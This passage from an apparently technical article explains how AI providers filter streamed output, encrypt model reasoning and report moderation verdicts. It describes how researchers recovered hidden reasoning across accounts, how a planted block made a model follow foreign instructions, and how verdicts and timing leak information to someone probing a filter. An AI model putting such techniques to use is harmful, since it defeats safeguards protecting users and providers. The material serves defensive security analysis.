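Microsoft's Copilot has behaved similarly. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* describes a user who asked for the meaning of "gyatt", a slang word people use when they see a large bottom. Copilot gave a fairly dry definition, stopped mid-sentence, erased everything and suggested a different topic. If a filter caused this, it was probably a false alarm, and a conspicuous one because the user saw the harmless answer disappear.

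Deleting text from the screen doesn't withhold it, because the user's device has already received it. The later instruction only changes what the app or web page displays, and relying on the app or page to withhold the text is the mistake that CWE-602 describes. Deletion can fail even when nobody intends any harm. The text stays on the screen if the connection drops before the instruction arrives, and when an application reads answers aloud, the user has already heard them.

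Removal still has some value for a person who comes across disturbing text by accident. At 80 tokens a second, a 677-word answer takes about 11 seconds to appear. If the chatbot deletes the answer two seconds after it finishes, someone reading at a normal pace of four words a second will have read only about 50 words. But a user who wanted the forbidden text has received all of it, and can tell from the deletion which answer the filter flagged.

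### Detectors trained on unfinished text

Developers train ordinary text detectors on complete answers. They can run one on a stream by rechecking the answer as each token arrives, but the detector then has to classify fragments unlike anything in its training data. Each check could also raise a false alarm, and a single answer can involve hundreds of checks.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured this problem and built the Streaming Content Monitor, a detector for unfinished text. They collected about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers and labelled the answers word by word. A language model first marked the harmful sentences. The researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful, and words such as "of" and "the" as harmless.

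The researchers trained the monitor to score each new token using only the prompt and the text so far. They also trained it to classify the complete answer, and penalised it when it labelled an answer harmful but labelled none of its tokens harmful. They intended this to teach it which openings tend to lead to harm. In use, the monitor stops the answer after counting *k* harmful tokens, where the service chooses *k*.

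The researchers compared detectors built on the same model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns):

| Detector | What it judged | Harmful answers caught | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Complete answers | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary | Unfinished answers | 98.4% | 67.9% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | Unfinished answers | 97.2% | 97.1% |

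On unfinished text, nearly a third of the ordinary detector's flags were false alarms. The monitor did better even when the ordinary detector saw complete answers, except at two smaller model sizes, where the ordinary detector was very slightly ahead.

The monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it needed 18% of an answer's tokens. Harmful answers in the collection average about 416 words, so without a buffer a typical user might see around 75 words before the stream stopped. These are good results, but the test answers came from the same collection as the training answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their word labels miss some of the subtler ways text can be harmful, and that the monitor may do worse on kinds of harm outside the collection.

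*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a detector trained to predict whether an unfinished answer will become harmful. An answer that has reached only "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a detector looking for harmful text might let it through. StreamGuard should give it a high score because most of the likely continuations would be harmful.

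To create training examples, the researchers took the beginning of an answer and had four language models each write four continuations. An existing safety detector scored the 16 completed answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the average became the target for that beginning:

target = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₆) / 16

If four of the continuations scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.25. StreamGuard learned to predict this number from only the prompt and the beginning of the response, so it doesn't need to generate continuations when in use.

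Kavumba and colleagues tested it on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 92.6% of the answers by the end of that sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, a detector of the same size that looks for the point where text becomes harmful, the figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9% in its stricter setting. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of a set of harmless answers that share many words with harmful requests.

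Forecasting therefore helped modestly. The standard of "by the end of the sentence" is also fairly generous for an unbuffered stream, because the user could already have received the entire harmful sentence.

The detectors in this study took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. If text were generated at 80 tokens a second and every token checked, even the slowest detector would let out fewer than two tokens between a recognisable violation and the verdict. StreamGuard waits for two alarms in a row before it acts, which adds one more token. For detectors this fast, exposure depends mainly on how much text they need to recognise the harm.

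### Balancing delay, exposure and false alarms

A developer who doesn't want to delay the text can reduce users' exposure to harmful output by having the detector act on weaker evidence, but the detector will then stop more harmless answers. Li and colleagues varied *k*, the number of harmful tokens their monitor counts before it stops an answer. As they raised *k* from 1 towards 10, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low *k* for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

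Kavumba and colleagues found a similar trade when they replaced the average of the 16 scores with the highest or the lowest:

| Score used as the training target | Harmful answers stopped by the end of the marked sentence | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

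Training on the highest score makes the detector treat the worst continuation as the likely one. Compared with training on the average score, this stopped another 2.5% of harmful answers in time and wrongly stopped another 2.3% of harmless ones. That would be a poor trade-off in most applications, because harmless answers are far more common. If one answer in a hundred were harmful, about 70% of the answers that Li and colleagues' monitor stopped would be harmless, according to the formula given earlier for flagged output.

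A short buffer may be a better way to reduce exposure. If a service had held back each sentence until StreamGuard had checked all of it, the sentence where the harm began would have stayed on the server in 92.6% of cases in Kavumba and colleagues' test, with no increase in false alarms. At 80 tokens a second, a 20-word sentence (about 27 tokens) takes a third of a second to produce. Few users would notice that delay, though some might if the model were slow or the sentences were long.

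The right balance also depends on what the filter is looking for. A card number is only a few tokens long, so almost any exposure is too much, and a service that filters personal data in a stream needs a buffer. Dangerous instructions may be useless without their later steps, so stopping them early can prevent most of the harm even if the user has seen the introduction.

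## Withheld reasoning returned as encrypted blocks

When a safety system flagged part of the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, Anthropic encrypted that part before sending it to the caller. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes how this worked on Bedrock. The caller received most of the reasoning as readable text and each flagged passage as a separate `redacted_thinking` block, which contained only a long string of random-looking characters. When the caller sent the block back with the next request, Anthropic decrypted it so that the model could use the passage again.

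Only the provider can decrypt the block, so this design can withhold a passage from a malicious caller as well as from the end user. How well this works depends on when the provider agrees to decrypt the block.

### Why the caller carries the reasoning

Many models generate working notes before they answer, and they often need those notes again later. Suppose someone asks a travel assistant whether to pack a coat for Paris:

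1. The caller sends the question and a list of tools the model can use.
2. The model reasons that it needs tomorrow's forecast, and asks for the weather tool.
3. The provider returns the tool request and the reasoning, and keeps no copy of the conversation.
4. The caller's program runs the tool, which reports 8°C and rain.
5. The caller sends a new request containing the question, the reasoning, the tool request and the result.
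6. The model continues from its earlier reasoning and answers.

If the caller left out the reasoning in the fifth step, the model would have a forecast but not the plan that led it to request one. In a longer task, such as fixing a program, it might have to work everything out again. Anthropic's *Thinking* therefore requires developers to send reasoning back while the model is using tools, and recommends doing so at other times.

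The provider could avoid this exchange by storing the conversation itself, but that costs money, and some customers forbid it. Deleting the flagged passage would be simpler, but it would leave a gap in the model's reasoning. Anthropic could encrypt the passage to hide it from people while still letting the model use it.

The presence of a redacted block showed developers that a detector had flagged part of the reasoning, and its length showed roughly how much. Developers had no way to check whether the flag was a false alarm. AWS suggested that they tell users that some reasoning "has been automatically encrypted for safety reasons".

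AWS says that Claude 4 models no longer produce redacted blocks. Anthropic's current documentation still says that its service might return them and tells developers to pass them back unchanged, so developers would be wise to keep the code that handles them.

### From flagged passages to all reasoning

With Claude 4, Anthropic started encrypting all of the model's reasoning, flagged or not. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a readable summary and put the encrypted original in a field named `signature`. A different model writes the summary, and on many newer models the developer has to request it. Anthropic charges for all the reasoning tokens but offers no setting that returns the original text.

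OpenAI's version looks similar. A sample in the developer forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* has a summary next to an `encrypted_content` field. Google also returns encrypted reasoning.

This general encryption is mainly meant to prevent copying through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. Reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how the original model reached its answers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test after training on answers alone, and 76.0% when the training data also included approximate reconstructions of the original model's reasoning.

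Withholding flagged content requires stronger protection than preventing copying. A would-be copier needs thousands of blocks, so a provider loses little if one customer reads some reasoning about a geometry problem, and it can limit the damage by slowing down or banning suspicious accounts. But if a block contains workable instructions for a weapon, letting even one person read it is too dangerous, and banning the account afterwards doesn't help much.

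A provider that encrypts reasoning to prevent copying also hides harmful material. Panfilov and colleagues note that providers train models to leave harmful information out of their answers, but not necessarily out of their reasoning, because doing so could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. In one of their tests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave car makers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its hidden reasoning described weaknesses that thieves exploit, so an output filter that checked only the answer would not have flagged it.

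Encrypting everything has one advantage over the Claude 3.7 design. If every response comes with an encrypted block, the caller can't tell from the block's presence that a detector flagged anything.

### What authenticated encryption checks

The blocks behave like the product of a standard method, authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD), though providers haven't published detailed descriptions of their encryption. Like ordinary encryption, AEAD makes a message unreadable without the key. It also lets the provider detect any change to the encrypted message and use the associated data to check that the message has come back in the right context.

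To encrypt a message *M*, the provider uses a secret key *K*, a number *N* that it never reuses with that key, and a description *A* of the context. The result is an unreadable ciphertext *C* and a short tag *T*:

Encrypt(*K*, *N*, *A*, *M*) = (*C*, *T*)

Decrypt(*K*, *N*, *A*, *C*, *T*) = *M*, or an error if anything doesn't match

The context *A* is the associated data. The provider doesn't have to put it in the block, because it can reconstruct it from the request that returns the block. That request shows the sending account, the intended model and the earlier messages. If the reconstructed context differs from the original, the tag doesn't match and decryption fails.

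Suppose account 17 uses a model called Large, and the provider returns an encrypted block after three messages. The table shows how the provider would treat later requests under two designs, one with an empty *A* and one in which *A* includes the account, the model and the earlier messages:

| Later request | Empty context | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| Same block, same conversation | Accepts | Accepts |
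| One character of the block changed | Rejects | Rejects |
| Block sent from account 52 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Block sent to a model called Small | Accepts | Rejects |
| An earlier message edited | Accepts | Rejects |

Under both designs, only someone with the key can read or alter the block directly. But if the context is empty, the provider will decrypt a genuine block for anyone who sends it, in any conversation.

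The provider decrypts the block for a model, which then writes text that the caller can read, so the secrecy of the reasoning depends partly on whether the model repeats it. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden", however good the encryption is. Tying a block to its context can't remove this limit, but it means the provider will decrypt the block for far fewer people and in far fewer situations.

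### Blocks accepted in the wrong conversation

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across encrypted reasoning when an AI agent he was setting up returned an error about a signature. He published his findings in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* on 29 May 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services rejected every reasoning block whose encrypted contents he had altered, but they accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in other sessions and in other accounts. OpenAI also accepted them across different models, while the Claude models were more restrictive.

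Green inferred that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers' reasoning. Even with a shared key, a provider could avoid the flaw by putting the account number in the associated data and rejecting blocks from other accounts. But anyone who obtained that key could decrypt every customer's blocks.

A service might accept a block without the model using it, so Green looked for signs that the model had read the contents. In one test, a social security number from the hidden reasoning in one session appeared in GPT-5.5's answer in a new session on another account. Most of his attempts to extract hidden information failed, and he called the project mostly disappointing. He still advised providers to stop accepting blocks across sessions and accounts, though he couldn't say exactly what harm might result.

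Neither company treated this as urgent. OpenAI told Green it couldn't reproduce his results, and his test programs reached the company too late. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications but might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green hadn't shown a practical attack, and he thought Anthropic's decision was mostly reasonable, even though both replies look complacent now.

He also found a leak that better encryption wouldn't fix. More reasoning produces a longer block and a slower response, so someone can learn a little about the reasoning without decrypting anything. In an artificial test, these signals revealed a short secret that the model had been told not to disclose. An end user who never receives the block can still measure the delay.

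### What the August 2026 paper recovered

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This was possible because the providers had not tied the encrypted blocks to a conversation or an account, and often had not tied them to a model either.

The recovered text seems to have been close to the original. Panfilov and colleagues compared its length with the reasoning token counts that the providers reported for 120 programming problems per model. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of the texts were within 5% of the reported length. This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers had no originals to compare word by word.

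The flaw also affected people who had never tried to read hidden reasoning. Developers often publish records of their agents' work, for example to let others reproduce an experiment. They can remove a password from the visible text, but they can't see whether an encrypted block also contains it. The researchers collected 6,708 published sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks.

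An automatic first check flagged 27,165 of these blocks (8.6%) as possibly containing sensitive information. Many of the hits were placeholders or the names of settings. A second, stricter check covered 6,950 of the flagged blocks and found real sensitive items in 1,028 of them (0.3% of all the blocks), which came from 328 sessions (4.9% of the sessions). If the other flagged blocks never had a second check, 1,028 is a minimum.

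Panfilov and colleagues give several totals for the items themselves, because some include benchmark sessions (standard tests of AI agents) and others don't. Adding up their detailed categories gives:

| Type of item | Distinct items, all sessions | Distinct items, genuine user sessions | Genuine items found only in hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
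| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The figures of 367 and 182 in the paper's summary include benchmark sessions. Some of those sessions feature an invented person with an invented passport and payment card, so not all of the 367 items are real people's details. The paper's total of 912 omits the "other" row. The total of 704 covers only genuine users, but 279 of those items are file or repository paths, which are usually much less damaging than passwords.

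The 126 credentials from genuine users are the most worrying. They consist of 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. The researchers' second check judged whether each one had the form of a real credential but did not consider whether it had expired, so we don't know how many still worked.

Only 64 of the 704 items, about 9%, were missing from the visible text of their sessions. Some users may have cleaned the text before publishing it, and in other cases the model may have brought in information from its memory of earlier work. Even if every user had cleaned the visible text, all 704 items would have remained in the encrypted blocks. The researchers also found that when users asked an agent to remove secrets from a project, the model sometimes listed those secrets in its hidden reasoning.

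The researchers also showed that a block from someone else could contain hidden instructions, which a model then followed in an unrelated session as if they were its own earlier reasoning. A developer who continues a published session can't inspect its blocks for such instructions.

### How the providers responded

The researchers reported the flaw to the providers before publishing. Every provider acknowledged the report, and the attack then stopped working. Panfilov and colleagues say the fixes include tying each block to the conversation and model that produced it.

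Blocks that people have already published are harder to protect, because a provider can't add context to copies it doesn't control. The researchers recommend that providers retire the old keys and refuse to decrypt anything encrypted with them. Customers could then no longer resume old sessions with the reasoning intact, so the researchers suggest a transition period in which customers could prove a session is theirs and get new blocks for it. They advise anyone sharing a session to delete its encrypted blocks first.

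In October 2026, after the fixes, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) reported a separate weakness that had exposed OpenAI's hidden reasoning.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests cover only the attacks that OpenAI thought to try. OpenAI also now drops a block if the caller has edited an earlier message.

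### Anthropic's checks on returned blocks

Anthropic now ties each block to its context by checking the earlier conversation, limiting which models can read the block and, for some models, limiting which accounts can use it. Its help article *Preserved thinking* describes the conversation check as a defence against distillation, because people who try to copy Anthropic's models often alter the earlier part of a conversation.

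Under that check, the instructions, the list of tools and all the messages before a block must be the same as when the model produced it. Anthropic introduced the check first for new accounts, where it sees the most abuse connected with distillation:

| Model | Accounts subject to the conversation check | Block limited to the account that created it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
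| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Those created from 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Those created from 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

The account limit most directly addresses the reuse of blocks from published sessions. If a stranger copies a block from a public log and sends it from an unrelated account, Anthropic drops the block and the model answers without it. Accounts within the same organisation can still share blocks. The limit doesn't stop someone who steals a developer's key, because the thief's requests come from the right account. The thief would still need a copy of the block, and the block could still fail the conversation check.

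The rules for models mostly allow blocks to move to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5, but Opus can't read Fable's. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, if a developer switches from Fable to Opus and back, Fable can read its earlier reasoning again as long as the program keeps the blocks. After a refusal, none of the substitute models Anthropic permits can read the first model's reasoning, so the substitute continues without it.

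### What the checks cost developers

The conversation check creates work for honest developers, because many programs edit old messages for good reasons. Some shorten a long conversation to save money. Others add a temporary reminder and remove it later, or change the list of tools partway through a task.

Suppose an agent has completed 20 turns, each with one encrypted block, and the developer's program shortens the user's message in turn 12. The blocks from turns 1 to 11 still match their context, but the nine from turns 12 to 20 do not. If the program instead updated the time in its main instructions before every request, all 20 blocks would fail, because those instructions come before every block.

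By default, the developer can then get an error, and Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* warns that resending the same request won't help. The developer can remove the block named in the error and all later ones, or tell Anthropic to drop blocks that don't match. The conversation can continue, but the model loses part of its reasoning and may have to repeat the work. Anthropic says dropping blocks can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which developers pay for, and recommends it only as a temporary measure.

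Anthropic also offers alternatives to the most common edits. It can summarise older turns on its own servers, and developers can add instructions or change tools later in a conversation without rewriting the beginning. Leaving the beginning unchanged saves money because Anthropic can reuse its earlier processing of that text. The adjustment is probably small for a new application, but a developer with an older agent may have to redesign how the agent stores conversations.

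If the online shop in the earlier example deletes a card number from a stored conversation, the model's later reasoning may still contain it. Anthropic tells developers to remove every block after the first place where private information appears. The shop can't tell which blocks contain the number, so it has to delete harmless reasoning too.

Panfilov and colleagues propose a looser rule that would interfere less with ordinary editing. Leaving out some random values that strengthen it, the context for each new block would be:

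*A*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(user, session, *H*(*R*ₙ))

Here *R*ₙ is the reasoning in the previous block and *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The provider would tie each block to a user, a session and the block before it, instead of to every earlier message. With some additions, customers could still branch a conversation, shorten it or move to a cheaper model. The researchers accept that this would make attacks harder without ruling them out. Anthropic's stricter rule restricts both attackers and honest developers more.

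### Storing the reasoning on the provider's servers

The provider could instead keep the reasoning and give the caller only a random identifier to send with the next request. The provider would then use the identifier to look up the reasoning. A published log would contain no encrypted text to decode. The provider would still need to check who was using the identifier, because an identifier that worked from any account would have much the same flaw as a block without context.

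Storage also makes deletion easier. The provider can erase one conversation from its servers, whereas it can't delete encrypted blocks from a developer's logs and backups. It could retire the key, but if all its customers share that key, they would all lose access to their old reasoning.

The drawback is that the provider has to retain the material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a promise to eligible customers not to keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. A law firm might want this for clients' documents. OpenAI treats its `store` setting as off for these customers, even if a request sets it to on. For the model to use its earlier reasoning, these customers have to keep the encrypted blocks themselves and send them back with later requests.

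Even customers who accept storage may want a copy they can move. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, another OpenAI forum thread, a developer complains that OpenAI won't provide encrypted reasoning for a stored response. The developer wanted to move conversations between projects and resume them after 30 days. Tying blocks tightly to an account or conversation can frustrate the same kind of customer.

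| | Encrypted block | Server storage |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the reasoning | The developer, in a form only the provider can decrypt | The provider |
| What a leaked log contains | Encrypted reasoning | An identifier |
| How the provider can withdraw it | By refusing to decrypt it | By deleting it |
| Compatible with a promise to retain nothing | Yes | No |

If the provider stored flagged reasoning itself, it would have to look after a collection of harmful material, but developers would not receive a copy. Returning the reasoning in encrypted blocks can leave harmful passages in thousands of developers' logs, where their secrecy depends on the provider's future decisions about keys and models.

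### Discarding the reasoning or letting developers read it

A provider can avoid both problems by deleting the reasoning after each turn. Panfilov and colleagues say that several providers support this. The model then loses access to its earlier reasoning, which matters more in a long programming task than in a casual chat. Some older Claude models worked partly this way. Anthropic returned their encrypted reasoning to developers, but after a turn ended, it removed the old blocks from later requests before the model read them. The blocks were then useless to the model but could remain in developers' logs indefinitely.

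O'Shei objects to any hiding of reasoning, because users pay for it and need it to supervise their agents. Reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so a developer who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important.

Summaries are an imperfect substitute for the withheld reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues compared summaries with recovered reasoning for 18 mathematics problems that Claude Opus 4.8 had attempted. In nine cases, the answer appeared in the reasoning before the working, and eight of the summaries kept that order. In the ninth, the summary changed "Let me verify by computing" to "Let me set up coordinates", so a reader would wrongly think the model had worked out the answer before giving it. One summary of an OpenAI model's reasoning contained no mathematics.

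Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, which competitors have less reason to copy. That would let many more people check how the models behave, but some of the reasoning would still contain harmful information. A provider could encrypt only the passages that a detector flags, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but any harmful passages the detector missed would remain readable.

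## Reporting a detection without returning the content

A provider can return a verdict without any copy of the flagged output. The caller then learns that the detector flagged something, and perhaps why. Black Forest Labs does this when it returns the status "Content Moderated" with an empty result. An encrypted block, by contrast, still gives the caller a copy of the output, even if only the provider can read it.

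### Checking every delivery

This design follows a rule called complete mediation, which computer scientists set out in the 1970s. It requires a system to check every access to every protected object, during start-up, crash recovery and maintenance as well as normal use. For an output filter, an access is any step that sends the model's output outside the code that generates and checks it. The system must therefore generate the output, check it and then deliver it, with no path that skips the check.

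Several designs described earlier keep flagged content out of their main field but expose it elsewhere. Callbacks in Diffusers deliver a picture before detection runs, asynchronous streaming delivers text while it runs, and Bedrock's trace includes the answer afterward, even if it was blocked.

Complete mediation also calls for caution in reusing stored verdicts. Suppose an image service caches pictures that have passed the filter, and the operator later tightens the threshold. Unless the service rechecks the cached pictures, it will keep delivering any that the new threshold would block.

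Under a companion rule, a system refuses access by default and grants it only for a positive reason. A filter built this way delivers output only after a verdict of "pass", so it withholds everything if the detector crashes. Azure's filter instead lets the request complete unfiltered. This keeps a shop's support bot running during an outage, but a service for children would probably do better to show an error.

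### A picture or a reason, never both

Safe Stable Diffusion's result, as Hugging Face documents it, has separate fields for the display pictures, the verdicts and the flagged originals. A safer function could return one result for each picture:

```
function make_pictures(prompt, count):
    results = empty list
    repeat count times:
        picture = generate(prompt)
        verdict = detect(picture)   # PASS, FLAGGED or CHECK_FAILED
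        if verdict is PASS:
            add Delivered(image = picture) to results
        else:
            add Withheld(reason = verdict) to results
    return results
```

A `Delivered` result has a field for an image but not for a reason, and a `Withheld` result has the reverse, so no result can both report a block and include the original image. Programmers call this structure a tagged union. AWS's *apply_guardrail* documents one in the requests developers send to Bedrock's detector, where each content block can hold text or an image but not both.

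This structure also avoids the two faults in the old function. If the detector flags the first of two pictures and passes the second, the caller gets a `Withheld` result followed by a `Delivered` one, and neither verdict overwrites the other. A batch of four produces four results instead of a crash. The gallery application that saved every picture it received would save only the one harmless picture.

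The application now has to draw its own placeholder, because the function no longer supplies a black square. A developer who tests only harmless prompts might forget to do this. Some programming languages can require code for both flagged and unflagged pictures, but Python normally doesn't, so the application might crash or show a broken picture the first time the detector flags something. Even then, it couldn't show the blocked picture, because the function doesn't return it.

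The function's author also has to keep the picture out of callbacks, logs and error messages, because the caller could recover it from them even if the result omits it.

### Who the redesigned function stops

If a provider runs this function on its own servers, a caller who triggers the detector receives a reason but not the picture, even if the caller is malicious or using a stolen key. Careless developers can't leak flagged pictures because they never receive them, and end users can't find them in the data sent to the browser. This doesn't help with pictures that the detector wrongly passes.

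The redesign prevents accidental exposure, although a malicious caller can still get around the check in a local library. A developer can save the whole result, attach it to an error report or forward it to a browser without exposing a blocked picture. Researchers can still get the originals, but only by deliberately leaving out the checker.

The drawback is that people like the learner with the toy cat would still see no picture and might still turn the checker off. They could at least tell from the `CHECK_FAILED` reason when the problem was a broken detector and not their picture.

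### Detectors that check content the caller already has

Some companies offer a detector as a separate service. The developer sends it text or an image, and it returns a verdict without generating anything. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free service that returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes ApplyGuardrail, which runs a Bedrock guardrail on text from any source.

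These services separate detection from delivery in the code. The detector returns a verdict, and the developer's program determines the response. The caller already has the content, so the detector can't withhold it from a malicious caller, who can also ignore the verdict or never request one. OpenAI's main stated purpose is to help developers protect their users and applications (*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026).

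Such a service can be very useful to an honest developer, who could put it inside a function like the one above so that the rest of the application never receives flagged text. They could also use it to check text that another filter doesn't cover. For example, the online shop could send ApplyGuardrail the tool arguments that its Bedrock guardrail doesn't otherwise check.

The developer still has to interpret the result correctly. ApplyGuardrail returns the masked text if it masked something, a stock message if it blocked the text, and an empty list if it took no action, in which case the application should display its own copy of the text. If the developer's code also treats a failed request as an empty list, the application will display unchecked text.

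OpenAI's scores can be misread in a similar way. Its detector supports images in only six of the 13 categories, and an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in the other seven, including sexual content involving minors. A developer could mistake that 0 for a clean result, even though the detector didn't check the image for that category. A separate field lists the kinds of input each score applies to, and it is empty for categories the detector didn't check.

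OpenAI also lets developers request a verdict along with a new answer. According to its documentation, "The model still generates normally," and the response contains the full answer and the scores. This resembles Bedrock's detect mode. OpenAI tells developers to look at the scores before showing the answer, and describes the scores as signals for the application's own policy. If the application streams the answer, the scores come after all the text. If the check itself fails, the response contains an error in place of the scores, and OpenAI's sample programs stop when they find one.

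A request like this gives the caller both the flagged output and a label identifying it, which the redesigned function prevents. Returning both is reasonable for a tool meant to help developers enforce their own rules, but it would be a poor way to enforce OpenAI's rules on developers.

### Apple's limits on the use of a verdict

An app that receives a photo or video can use Apple's detector to check whether it is sensitive. The detector returns a yes or no, and can now also report whether it found sexual content, gore or violence, or both. According to Apple, the analysis uses machine learning on the device. Apple's *Sensitive Content Analysis* tells developers not to display flagged media until the user decides what to do.

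The app already holds the picture, as it would with OpenAI's service, so Apple restricts the use of the detection result rather than access to the picture. Apple's *Detecting sensitive content in media and providing intervention options* tells developers not to send any information off the device about whether the framework flagged something. Apple says the framework exists to spare people unwanted content, "not as a way for an app to report on someone's behavior".

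Apple has three ways to enforce these conditions:

- The app needs an entitlement, a permission built into its digital signature. Apple doesn't offer it to developers with free accounts or for apps built under its Enterprise programme.
- The detector works only if the person has turned on a warning setting or a parent has turned on the equivalent control for a child. People can also turn off the warnings for a single app.
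- Apple's developer agreement forbids apps to transmit the verdict, and Apple can revoke an app's entitlement.

The ban on transmission depends partly on developers' honesty, because an app that has the verdict could send it somewhere before Apple noticed. The ban also covers only Apple's verdict. Apple tells developers to let adults send pictures without a check, and a company could run its own detector on the pictures that reach its servers.

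Without the entitlement, the framework never returns a positive result. An app that skips the settings check could therefore treat every picture as harmless. Apple's sample code checks whether analysis is available before it submits a picture, which keeps "not checked" separate from "not sensitive".

An adult sees a warning and can show the picture with one tap. A child goes through two screens and gets the option to message a grown-up. This design helps people avoid seeing such a picture by accident, but it isn't meant to stop someone who wants to see it.

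### How much information a verdict carries

Apple treats even a yes-or-no verdict about someone's photo as private. With a hosted model, the concern is instead that each verdict reveals a little about the filter, and someone looking for its limits can combine verdicts to learn more about them.

A verdict with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit. Azure's four harm categories, with four severity levels each, allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations, or up to 8 bits.

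| Verdict | Possible values | Most information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Apple: clean, sexual, violent, or both | 4 | 2 bits |
| Anthropic: no refusal, one of five categories, or a refusal with no category | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Azure: four categories at four levels | 256 | 8 bits |
| OpenAI: 13 yes-or-no categories, without scores | 8,192 | 13 bits |

These are upper limits, and a verdict reaches its limit only if every value is equally likely. If a detector flags a share *p* of outputs, the average information in a yes or no is:

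*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If a detector flags one output in a hundred, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits of information on average. An honest developer therefore learns very little from a typical verdict, which is nearly always "no". A person testing the filter sends material that could go either way, and so learns close to one bit from each verdict.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that the number of requests an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each reply reveals about the target.

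A response can reveal information beyond the verdict. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists what services like OpenAI's and Anthropic's already return with an answer, including the reason it ended, the number of tokens, the timing of the stream and any errors. If a provider withholds a finished answer but reports that the model wrote 900 tokens, the caller knows roughly how long the answer was. A provider that wants to reveal only a one-bit verdict would have to hide or round off these details too, but developers use some of them to check their bills.

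### What an honest developer needs to know

A verdict with too little detail can leave an honest developer unable to find the cause of a problem. In *o3 deep research*, a thread on a Microsoft forum, a developer describes a research agent that finds and reads documents. It sometimes stopped partway through a task, and the only reason given was `content_filter`. The developer couldn't tell whether the prompt or the model's answer had triggered the filter, and asked how to debug it.

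Including the category in a report can make a false alarm obvious. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, another developer says that Azure blocked a chatbot's text as "Sexual (medium)". The text was a French instruction to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you". The category made it clear that the detector was wrong. If the filter had reported only that the text was flagged, the developer might have spent hours looking for a fault in the program.

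The severity level helps developers who set their own thresholds. Microsoft's settings table is wrong to list the "Low" threshold as the least restrictive, because that threshold flags everything of low severity or above. A developer who follows the table and then sees harmless answers blocked at low severity can work out that the threshold is stricter than described.

Categories probably help honest developers more than they help attackers. Someone trying to get instructions for malware already knows what the request is about, so they learn little from the label "cyber". A precise score is more useful to them, because they can see whether a change to the request raised or lowered it. A filter that enforces the provider's policy against its callers should therefore probably return a category without a score. Developers enforcing their own policy on their own users need the scores and can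 keep them on their server.

The balance would be different if the category itself were secret, or so broad that it was uninformative. Detection is also more reliable for some categories than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI reports that its detector scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. The tests date from September 2024, and such scores depend partly on how common each category was in the test material. Even so, a developer has more reason to suspect a mistake when the reported category is threatening harassment.

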